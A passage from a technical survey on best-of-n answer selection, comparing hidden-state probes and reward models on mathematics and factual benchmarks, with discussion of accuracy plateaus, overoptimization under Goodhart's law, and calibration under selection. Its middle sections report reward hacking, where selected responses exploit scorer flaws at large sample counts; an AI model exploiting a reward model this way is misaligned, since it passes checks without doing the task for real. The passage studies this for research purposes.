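|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 68% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 63.3% | 18% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 83.8% | 11% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 55% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 9% |
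| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 88.4% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 94.9% | 4% |

CLUE's top choice beats majority voting in four of the nine rows, ties in two and loses in three. The high shares for AIME rest on only 30 problems per contest, so one more correct choice adds 3.3 points of accuracy. On AIME 2024, that would raise Nemotron's share by about 11 points and roughly double DeepSeek's, because only 6.2 points separate DeepSeek's single-sample accuracy from the ceiling.

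CLUE's results are weaker on GPQA, which has more questions. For Polaris, picking a response at random would have been more accurate than using CLUE's choice. Two things could lower the shares. The ceiling includes lucky guesses, which are common with four options and 64 attempts, and the centroids come from mathematics. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the GPQA test with centroids built from science questions, so their results can't separate the two effects.

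The classification results again show that a pooled accuracy figure can mean little. On AIME 2024, CLUE labelled 81% of individual solutions correctly for both Nemotron and Polaris. Only 45% of Nemotron's solutions are correct, so labelling them all incorrect would have scored 55%, far below CLUE. But labelling all of Polaris's solutions correct would have scored 79%, nearly matching CLUE.

CLUE has results only at n = 64, so there is no curve for it. *Beyond Logits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes Latent Velocity Entropy, another score that needs no training. It measures how strongly the model's internal representations change during generation and how concentrated those changes are. The idea is that successful reasoning involves a few large updates, while unsuccessful reasoning involves many scattered ones. A normalised version nearly matched majority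 voting on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with far fewer samples. This suggests the score is efficient at small n, but doesn't show whether it keeps improving at the sample counts where voting levels off.

### A linear score for every token

SWIFT is closer to an ordinary linear probe, but it reads the whole response instead of one or two positions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, join the hidden states of all layers at each token into one long vector. A linear map turns the vector into two numbers, a reward r_t and a gate, which a sigmoid turns into a weight g_t. The score of a response is the weighted average

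score = (sum over tokens of g_t × r_t) / (sum over tokens of g_t)

The gate gives informative tokens more weight in the score, and the division keeps responses from scoring higher just because they have more tokens. The map has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, depending on the language model. Guo and colleagues fitted it separately for each dataset, on 6,000 questions with eight responses each, and tested it on 500 questions at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64.

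The experiments used three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks: MATH, GSM8K and the multiple-choice set AQuA-RAT. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by 14.1 points from one sample to four, by 4.3 from four to 16, and by 0.9 from 16 to 64. In the last step, accuracy rose in seven combinations, stayed level in one and fell in one. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 54.6% to 53.6% on MATH, a difference of five questions out of 500, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 59.4% to 62.6% on the same benchmark.

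The method also worked outside mathematics. On a test of code comprehension and on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 8.0 points for all three models as the number of samples increased from 16 to 64.

Guo and colleagues compared scorers trained on hidden states with the same kind of scorer trained on the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities. On MATH with 64 samples, the hidden-state scorers averaged 59.7% over the three models, and the logit scorers averaged 54.6%. Most of the layers seem unnecessary, however. For Llama-3.1-8B, a scorer that used four layers averaged 74.5% over the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.6% for one that used all of them.

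It is less clear what information the scorer uses from those states. Some of its largest positive and negative contributions come from numbers and mathematical symbols, but others come from the words "answer" and "boxed" and from the marker that ends the response. A response that stops without a proper answer would lack some of these. The rise in accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, from 53.0% with one sample to 80.0% with four, may therefore come partly from avoiding incomplete responses.

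### When voting overtakes the probe

LiLaVe, introduced in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025), scores a response using only the hidden states of its last 16 tokens in five layers, which makes 80 vectors. For each vector, a set of boosted decision trees estimates the probability that the response is correct. The trees are built over 30 rounds, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The score is the average of the 80 probabilities. Because the scorer consists of trees, its size can't be compared directly with the weight counts of the other methods.

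The tests used Llama 3.1 8B with 1 to 16 samples per question at a temperature of 1. They covered MATH, simple linear equations, and two sets of grade-school problems generated from templates. Choosing the top-scored response was less accurate than majority voting at the higher sample counts. Weighting each response's vote by its score was the most accurate method throughout, so the scores did contain useful information.

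Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that false positives are responsible, since they become more likely as n grows. This fits the theory of the score tails, but they did not test it, for instance by checking whether the wrong responses the probe selected had unusually high scores. The crossing alone does not show that probe-selected accuracy fell, because voting would also overtake a probe whose accuracy was level or rising slowly.

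By contrast, Kim and colleagues' probe beat majority voting at every n on every benchmark. Pooled AUROC does not explain the difference, since it was 0.88 both for LiLaVe on MATH500 and for Kim and colleagues' probe on MATH. Part of LiLaVe's AUROC must come from recognising easy questions, because hidden states from the first few tokens already predicted correctness well above chance, when the responses to a question had hardly begun to differ.

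### A small language model as the scorer

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest beyond a simple probe. It feeds hidden states into a second language model with 0.6 billion parameters and trains all of it. Its results apply to small probes only by analogy, and they are valuable mainly because the paper reports the ceiling at every n up to 64.

The method splits the reasoning into steps at each blank line and takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of every step. The small model reads the sequence of these states and assigns each step probabilities of being right, wrong or neutral. A response's score is the average probability of "right" over its steps.

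Training labels each step right or wrong based only on whether the response's final answer is correct. Many of those labels must be mistaken, because a wrong response can start with several sound steps. The neutral class is meant to limit the effect of these mistakes. The loss is −log(p_right + p_neutral) for a step in a correct response and −log(p_wrong + p_neutral) for a step in a wrong one, so the scorer can avoid a penalty by classifying a doubtful step as neutral. The loss would be zero if it classified every step as neutral, but in practice it learned a useful ranking and did better than a version with only two classes.

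Yu and colleagues trained on about 134,000 responses, half of them correct, and tested on six mathematics contests with 260 problems in all. The responses came from Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.6 with a 10,000-token limit. The table gives the number of problems solved. The baseline for the recovered share is 104.4 problems, the average of the paper's seven single-response results.

| n | TrajSelector | Majority vote | Ceiling | Recovered share |
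|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 111 | 131 | 62% |
| 10 | 124 | 108 | 148 | 45% |
| 16 | 130 | 122 | 161 | 45% |
| 32 | 137 | 124 | 168 | 51% |
| 48 | 143 | 130 | 171 | 58% |
| 64 | 150 | 144 | 183 | 58% |

Accuracy rises at every step, with no sign of a plateau. Between 16 and 64 samples it rises by 7.7 points (20 problems), compared with 1.6 points for Kim and colleagues' probe and 0.9 for SWIFT on mathematics. The recovered share also rises after n = 16, so the selector improves faster than the ceiling, whereas the factual probe's share on TriviaQA fell between 16 and 32 samples.

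The last row calls for some caution because its BeyondAIME results suggest an unusually favourable batch of responses. On this contest, the largest with 100 problems, majority voting solved 25 at n = 16, 32 and 48, then 35 at n = 64, and the ceiling rose from 46 to 55 over the same step. TrajSelector's results still trend upward without BeyondAIME. On the other five contests, it solved 101 problems at n = 16, 106 at 32, 110 at 48 and 113 at 64.

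TrajSelector's lead over voting is less secure. TrajSelector solved 13 more problems than voting at both 32 and 48 samples, but only six more at 64. With responses from the larger Qwen3-14B at n = 32, the paper reports average accuracies of 67.9% for TrajSelector and 60.3% for voting. But the paper's counts of solved problems give TrajSelector an average of 62.3%, which cuts its lead from nearly eight points to about two. In total, TrajSelector solved 145 problems and voting solved 142.

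### The results side by side

The next table shows each scorer's results averaged over models or benchmarks, with TrajSelector's counts converted to percentages of all 260 problems. LiLaVe is missing because its curves end at 16 samples and appear only as plots.

| Scorer and data | Trained parameters | Single sample | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Ceiling at n = 64 | Recovered share at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
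| Probe of Kim and colleagues, five benchmarks | 1.6 million | 40.0% | 46.9% | 50.5% | 52.1% | not given | unknown |
| SWIFT, MATH, three models | 0.2–0.3 million | 45.7% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% | not given | unknown |
| SWIFT, GSM8K, three models | 0.2–0.3 million | 71.0% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 90.5% | not given | unknown |
| SWIFT, AQuA-RAT, three models | 0.2–0.3 million | 50.7% | 68.6% | 74.4% | 75.3% | not given | unknown |
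| TrajSelector, six contests | 0.6 billion | 40.2% | 46.5% (n = 5) | 50.0% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 58% |
| CLUE, AIME 2024, three models | none | 70.4% | not tested | not tested | 80.0% | 85.6% | 63% |
| CLUE, AIME 2025, three models | none | 62.1% | not tested | not tested | 66.7% | 82.2% | 23% |
| CLUE, GPQA, three models | none | 50.7% | not tested | not tested | 51.9% | 89.0% | 3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the scorers, because the models, problems, temperatures and token limits all differ. In every row with a full curve except TrajSelector's, more than half of the total improvement comes by the fourth sample. None of the small trained scorers has a known ceiling, so the table gives recovered shares only for a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier and a method that requires no training.

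### Why these curves differ from the factual ones

Gains from selection can differ even when the ceiling leaves similar room for improvement. With 32 samples, the ceiling for Qwen3-8B on the six contests is 24 points above single-sample accuracy (40% to 65%). In Xi and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-14B on the factual benchmark NQ-open, it was about 25 points above. TrajSelector recovered 51% of the possible improvement on the contests, while the factual probe recovered only 7% on NQ-open because its scores ranked the responses less well. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the factual probe was linear and was trained on a different dataset, TriviaQA, while TrajSelector is large and was trained on mathematics.

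One possible explanation is that long solutions give the scorer more to choose from, because they almost never repeat, unlike short factual answers. That variety raises the chance of drawing a correct solution that scores highly, but also of drawing a wrong one that does. Longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, yet their curve on TriviaQA was flat from 16 to 32 samples.

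Mathematical answers are also easier to check. A program can compare a number or an expression with the answer key, so the probe's training labels are cleaner than those from a language model judging free text. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the CLUE paper, limits its method to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure. Yu and colleagues argue separately that checking a solution is easier than finding one. That is plausible for a derivation, which may contain a visible error, but less so for the name of a record label, which the model either remembers or doesn't. No study has tested either idea, for example by adding errors to a mathematics probe's training labels until they are as noisy as labels for factual questions.

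Solve rates also affect the gain from probe selection, but it is hard to tell how from averages. Kim and colleagues' model solves 27% of AIME problems and 24% of Omni-MATH problems with one sample. With 64 samples, the probe adds 21 points on AIME and 9 on Omni-MATH. This could be because more of the Omni-MATH problems are practically out of the model's reach, or because the probe ranks solutions to them less well. Knowing each benchmark's ceiling, the accuracy with perfect selection, would distinguish the two explanations.

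The studies also sampled at different temperatures. For one LiLaVe verifier on GSM8K, pooled AUROC was 0.79 on greedy responses and 0.91 on responses sampled at a temperature of 1.1. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that high temperatures produce errors that are easier to spot. Kim and colleagues and Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which may have both lowered the single-sample baseline and made errors easier for the probe to detect. Xi and colleagues used 0.6 for their factual questions, but Yu and colleagues used the same temperature for the contests, so temperature can't explain every steep curve.

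The most important possibility to rule out may be that some of the gain comes from avoiding unfinished responses. Contest solutions can run to many thousands of tokens, and both Kim and colleagues' limit of 4,096 and Yu and colleagues' limit of 10,000 probably cut some of them short. A scorer can gain a good deal just by avoiding these, as in the reranking test on looped models. Factual answers rarely reach such limits. None of the experiments with the plain probe, CLUE or TrajSelector includes a selector that uses length alone, so it is unknown how much of their gain comes from judging the reasoning.

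## Whether accuracy falls when n becomes large

There is little direct evidence on whether probe-selected accuracy keeps rising, levels off or falls beyond 64 samples. No study seems to have measured a probe at several sample counts in the hundreds. Researchers have tested reward models and other verifiers with up to 60,000 samples and have seen all three outcomes, but these results apply to probes only by analogy.

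The only direct result comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 responses per factual question. On average, the probe's choice was more accurate than greedy decoding or a random answer. Accuracy may still have been higher at 50 or 100 samples, but there are no results at smaller n to compare.

Telling a plateau from a decline also takes many questions. If raising n changes whether the selected answer is correct on 10% of questions, the measured change in accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 points with 500 questions and ±1 point with about 3,800. Guo and colleagues measured SWIFT's one-point fall on MATH between 16 and 64 samples on 500 questions, so it is compatible with a plateau or even a small gain.

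### How strongly n samples select

Selection makes high-scoring responses more common among returned answers than among ordinary samples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much the two distributions differ. It is the average, over returned responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under selection to its probability under ordinary sampling. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

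Let u be the share of ordinary samples that score below a given response. If scores never tie, best-of-n returns that response n·u^(n−1) times as often as the model samples it. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. For the highest-scoring of n responses, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
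| KL in nats | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

At large n, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats of selection pressure, so testing a probe with 64 samples already applies more than half the pressure of 1,000 samples.

For short answers, the formula overstates the pressure. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. If the model gives the answer that the probe scores highest with probability q, the system eventually returns that answer every time as n grows, and the divergence stops rising at ln(1/q). For an answer that the model gives half of the time, that limit is 0.7 nats, about as much as the formula gives for four samples. On many factual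 questions, 1,000 samples are therefore a milder test than the formula's value of 5.9 nats suggests.

The ratio n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, which also limits how much harm selection can do. If responses that the probe wrongly scores highly make up 0.001% of samples, they can make up at most 1% of returned answers at n = 1,000. But the divergence doesn't measure the quality of the scorer, because random scores produce the same divergence as good ones and leave accuracy unchanged at every n.

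### Early evidence of peaks and plateaus

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) was an early report of a decline. The researchers introduced GSM8K and fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to solve its problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and trained a second network, which started as a copy of the first, to predict whether each solution was correct. On test problems, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to larger searches eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier.

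This verifier resembles a probe in that it started from the generator's weights and learned from the generator's solutions. But training changed the whole network, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the language model unchanged and fits only a small classifier to its hidden states.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same problem for reward models that predict human preferences (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Human judgements of so many responses would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses by proxy score and measured the gold scores of those selected.

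The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and a single sample scores zero on average. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it with 60,000 samples.

The formula implies a slow decline after the peak. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak were at n = 64, the selected responses would keep 87% of their maximum gain at n = 1,000, and the gain would not reach zero until n was about 890,000. If a probe followed the same law, a test on a few hundred questions might not detect that it had passed its peak. The law describes an average quality score for responses to open-ended instructions, so accuracy on questions with right and wrong answers may not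 follow it.

Gao and colleagues discuss several versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In the regressional version, the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true score on average. This kind of noise slows the improvement in true score but never reverses it.

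In the extremal version, selection favours responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main cause of the decline they measured. A probe with the same problem would show a drop in local precision among its highest scores.

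More training data and larger proxies both reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive an upper bound on performance from information theory, and the resulting law explains 97–99% of the variation in their experiments. It holds both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the model's probabilities towards high scores.

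*Large Language Monkeys* reports the best-known plateau. Brown and colleagues tested majority voting, picking the response scored highest by a reward model called ArmoRM, and voting weighted by ArmoRM's scores on MATH and GSM8K. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples, although the abstract gives the figure as several hundred. On MATH, the method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples gained about one problem out of 128. Voting has to level off once the most common answer is settled, but picking the highest-scored response has no such limit, so its plateau must come from how the reward model scores responses.

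### False positives and the cost of a wrong answer

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses unit tests as the verifier for short programming tasks. The system samples until a program passes, so it follows the threshold rule, and its accuracy can only rise towards the precision of the accepted programs. The paper is sometimes read as showing that accuracy falls with more samples, but its downward curves measure something other than accuracy.

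To measure that precision, Stroebl and colleagues ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had more false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited sampling.

The curves turn down when false positives are penalized. In this analysis, an accepted correct program earns 1 point, an accepted wrong program loses c points, and a task with no accepted program earns nothing. If a fraction r of the accepted programs for a task are correct, accepting one earns r − c(1 − r) points on average. This is positive only when r is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard and have a low r, so later attempts can lose more points than they earn. With such penalties, the best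 number of attempts was often five or fewer.

The same reasoning applies to a probe if the system gives no answer when every score is below a threshold. More samples then make it more likely that some response passes the threshold, including on questions the system would have done better not to answer. When the system always returns its top-scored response, accuracy falls only if the ranking gets worse near the top.

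### Ten thousand responses per problem

The largest recent test, by Yano and colleagues, uses responses that Brown and colleagues released. It covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that tried to solve it, with 10,000 responses per pair. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems. Six reward models, all among the top performers on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, scored every response. The team estimated accuracy at each n by drawing n responses at random 1,000 times.

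The paper tabulates accuracy up to n = 8,192 for four of the reward models, over all problems and over a subset in which reward hacking occurs.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 512 | All, n = 8,192 | Subset, n = 32 | Subset, n = 512 | Subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
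| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy rises at every step for all four models, but slowly, by about 0.75 points per doubling of n for the best model and 0.35 for the worst. RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, which is not in the table, showed reward hacking particularly often. A high rank on a reward-model benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee good selection at large n.

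Part of the steep fall in the subset's accuracy comes from selection, because the subset contains the cases where hacking occurs. The size of the pool makes this worse. A draw of 8,192 of the 10,000 responses without replacement includes the highest-scoring one 82% of the time. If that response is wrong, accuracy on the problem can't exceed 18%. At n = 8,192, the subset's accuracy depends heavily on one response per problem. The average over all problems doesn't have this selection bias.

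Judging by the score distributions, accuracy should decline more often than the averages show. The paper compares the scores of correct and wrong responses for six reward models on three combinations of dataset and generator. Correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, but wrong responses had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions were for the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH. On 71% of individual problems, correct responses had the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread, which makes accuracy rise and then fall if the scores are Gaussian. On another 10%, wrong responses had both the higher mean and the larger spread. Under the Gaussian theory, accuracy would eventually tend to zero on about 80% of problems.

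This probably didn't show in the averages because the fall can start at a very large n. For the largest Skywork model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MATH solutions, the mean scores are 8.3 and 4.7 and the variances are 7.1 and 12. Under the tail theory, these values give a turning point n* of about 25,000, beyond the range of the experiment, though rounding in the second variance alone could put it anywhere from 5,000 to 200,000. The same calculation gives about 4 for RAMO, which fits its frequent hacking, but about 13 for the Allen AI model, whose average accuracy was still rising at 8,192. Means and variances taken over a whole dataset are evidently a poor guide to where accuracy will start to fall.

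Given these results, the plateau in *Large Language Monkeys* may be due to the scorer rather than to repeated sampling. Both studies used the same pool of responses, but accuracy stopped rising at around 100 samples with ArmoRM and kept rising into the thousands with newer reward models. The comparison isn't exact, because the average for the newer reward models also includes weaker generators and other datasets. Weak generators rarely produce correct solutions, so their accuracy has more room to rise at large n.

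### Hidden-state and text scorers on the same responses

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing the analogy directly, although only up to 64 samples. They compared SWIFT, their linear scorer on hidden states, with six reward models that read the text of the same responses. They also fine-tuned one of the reward models, Eurus, on solutions by the language models in the experiment. The next table covers the change in accuracy from 16 to 64 samples across nine combinations of three language models and three mathematics benchmarks.

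| Scorer | Rose | Level | Fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT (hidden states) | 7 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Skywork | 8 | 0 | 1 | +1.5 |
| RLHFlow | 5 | 0 | 4 | +0.2 |
| UltraRM | 3 | 0 | 6 | −0.4 |
| Eurus | 4 | 0 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Eurus, fine-tuned | 2 | 1 | 6 | −0.9 |
| Starling | 2 | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 1 | 1 | 7 | −1.8 |

Most of the text-based reward models were already losing accuracy at sample counts where SWIFT, which reads hidden states, still gained a little. Skywork reads only text and gained more than SWIFT, so reading hidden states can't explain the difference. Many of the individual changes are also within the noise for 500 questions.

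Eurus had the most striking decline. On the multiple-choice set AQuA-RAT with responses from Ministral-8B, its accuracy fell from 56.6% with one sample to 48.4% with four, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. Fine-tuning almost eliminated this decline and raised accuracy with 64 samples to 71.0%. The fine-tuned version still lost accuracy between 16 and 64 samples in six of the nine combinations. Training on a model's own responses seems to prevent a collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that more samples will help.

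### How far the analogy holds

One reason to expect probes to hold up is that best-of-n can only choose among hidden states that arise when the model writes ordinary responses, and it can't make any kind of response more than n times as common. An attacker with access to the probe's weights could instead adjust a hidden state directly until its score was high. The limits on best-of-n rule out the worst attacks, but they apply to reward models too, and Cobbe and colleagues and Gao and colleagues still measured declines when reward models selected among ordinary samples.

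A stronger argument is that a probe can be trained on the same model's responses to similar questions, sampled at the same temperature. Many reward models are trained on other models' text, so they may face unfamiliar kinds of errors as soon as they are used. The improvement in Eurus after fine-tuning supports this argument. But the argument has limits, because Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was trained on the generator's own solutions and its accuracy still peaked at about 400 samples.

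A probe's small size could either help or hurt its accuracy at large n. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models overoptimized more, but a probe's parameter count is a poor measure of its capacity, because a full-sized language model has already computed its inputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on OlympiadBench, the larger of two hidden-state scorers lost accuracy between 16 and 64 samples, while the small probe gained slightly.

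Accuracy may fall at large n mainly because the training data contain few responses with scores as high as those the probe selects. With 1,000 samples, the returned response typically comes from about the top 0.1% of scores for its question. Kim and colleagues trained their probe on 224 problems with 64 responses each, 14,336 in all, so only about 14 training responses would be that extreme. If a few of them are wrong for an unusual reason, they barely affect the fit. A linear probe's raw score also rises without limit as a hidden state moves further along the probe's direction, even beyond all the training examples.

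Some evidence suggests that probes can score rare responses accurately. On 7.2% of all questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples. The wrong answers used to train the probe were sampled at a temperature of 2, so they probably covered a wider range of mistakes than those it scored at a temperature of 1. But a decline in accuracy depends on how the probe scores rare wrong answers rather than rare correct ones, and on most questions it scored at least one wrong answer above the reference.

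Using the probe in conditions that differ from its training adds a separate risk. At a higher temperature, the model often has to continue from text it would seldom write at a lower one, so its hidden states differ from those in the probe's training data. New tasks can have the same effect. Such a shift can lower accuracy even at n = 2, and at large n the system has more chances to draw a response that the probe misjudges badly.

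A probe's most common mistakes may have less effect than rare ones on how accuracy changes with n. If the model consistently gives a wrong answer and the probe scores it highly, the probe will select that answer even when n is small. Accuracy on the question will be low, but it won't fall much further as n grows. Accuracy declines with n only if some wrong responses are rare and score higher than the correct ones. Nobody has measured how often probes give rare wrong responses such high scores.

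When a probe is used under conditions that match its training, the evidence suggests that accuracy is more likely to plateau or decline slowly than to collapse, at least up to a few hundred samples. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for a probe used on a new task or at a new temperature.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Much of the necessary data already exists for factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues have 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions, with a correctness label and a probe score for each distinct answer. The best-of-k formula could be applied to these answers to plot accuracy up to n = 250 or even 500 without new sampling, as long as the calculation counts each repeated answer as often as it occurred.

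Testing this on reasoning tasks would take more work. Researchers could run the responses released by Brown and colleagues through the original models again to obtain their hidden states, which takes much less compute than generating new text. But with only 128 problems per benchmark, the margin of error on a change in accuracy would be about ±5.5 points if 10% of outcomes changed. Reducing it to ±2 points would take nearly 1,000 problems. A pool of 4,000 responses per problem, four times the largest n, would then require about 4 million responses per language model.

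The experiment should compare several scorers on those same responses:

- a linear probe trained on the same kind of task at the same temperature
- identical probes trained on another task or at another temperature
- a text-based reward model fine-tuned on the first probe's training responses and labels
- a selector that uses only length and whether the response is complete.

The experimenters would choose the layer and all other settings using a separate set of problems, then plot accuracy and pass-at-n from 1 to 1,000 samples. They should also count how many problems show a rise in accuracy and how many show a fall, because rises and falls can cancel out in the average.

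If the text-based model's accuracy declines and the matched probe's does not, results from reward models are a poor guide to probes. If accuracy declines only for the mismatched probes, the cause is the shift in hidden states. If it declines for the matched probe too, the next step is to retrain that probe with many more responses per problem, including the wrong ones it scored highest. If the peak in accuracy then moves to a larger n, that would suggest the original training data had too few examples of rare errors. Otherwise, the hidden states, or at least a linear reading of them, probably don't separate those errors from correct responses.

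## How selection distorts the probe's confidence

A logistic probe's score estimates the probability that a response is correct, so a system can show the score to users as its confidence or withhold an answer whose score is too low. If the probe is well calibrated, 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually check this on single responses, but the system returns the highest-scoring of n responses. A response that scores 0.8 is often less likely to be correct when it is the highest-scoring of n than when it is drawn at random.

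### When the top score equals accuracy

Suppose that in every set of n responses to every question, a response with score s has probability s of being correct, even given all the other responses in the set. Picking the highest score uses only information from the set, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The selected response is then correct with probability equal to its own score, and averaging over questions gives

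accuracy after selection = average top score

When the n responses are independent draws, it is enough for the scores to be calibrated on each question separately, which is a weaker condition. Calibration here means that local precision at any given score equals that score.

A probe that is calibrated on average over questions can still be miscalibrated on the responses it selects. Responses that score 0.8 might be correct 90% of the time on some questions and 60% on others, and the errors could cancel. Selection changes how much each question counts. If a share F of the responses to a question score below 0.8, a response that scores 0.8 beats the other n − 1 with probability F^(n−1). With n = 64, that probability is 94% if one response in 1,000 scores higher, but only 0.1% if one in ten does. At large n, top scores of 0.8 therefore come mostly from questions where 0.8 is unusually high.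 If noise made the score that high, it overstates the chance of being correct.

### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

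Smith and Winkler illustrate this distortion with three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment would be about 2.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less quickly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after Tim Nieman found an error in the simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%. For a probe, the effect should be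 strongest when the responses to a question are all about equally likely to be correct, because noise then determines which one scores highest.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior distribution of plausible values and moves each estimate towards the prior mean, moving noisier estimates further. A calibrated probe already makes this kind of correction for single responses, but that is not enough when the system selects the best of n.

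### An example in which only confidence rises

Suppose that each question has its own true accuracy, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, and that all responses to a question share it. For each response, the probe receives this accuracy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct shrinkage factor for one such signal is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8, so

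score = 0.5 + 0.8 × (signal − 0.5)

With normal distributions, this score is perfectly calibrated at n = 1. Its standard deviation among responses to the same question is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and all of that variation is noise. The highest of n normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Accuracy stays at 0.5 because every response to a question is equally likely to be correct, but the average top score rises to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.69, so it overstates accuracy more as n grows.

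Selection also changes how often responses with a given score are correct. Among single responses that score 0.8, 80% are correct. Among selected responses that score 0.8, about 74% are correct at n = 4, 69% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 64.

These figures are approximate because the normal distribution allows accuracies and probabilities below 0 or above 1. It puts about 1% of the true accuracies outside that range, and about 3% of the top scores at n = 64 above 1.

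The shrinkage fails here because it uses one signal at a time. Suppose a question has four signals of 0.38, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.65. Shrinkage turns the highest signal into a score of 0.62. But all four signals measure the same accuracy, so a Bayesian who used them together would start from their average, 0.505, and end with an estimate almost exactly equal to it. In this example, the best confidence for the returned response comes from the average score rather than the highest.

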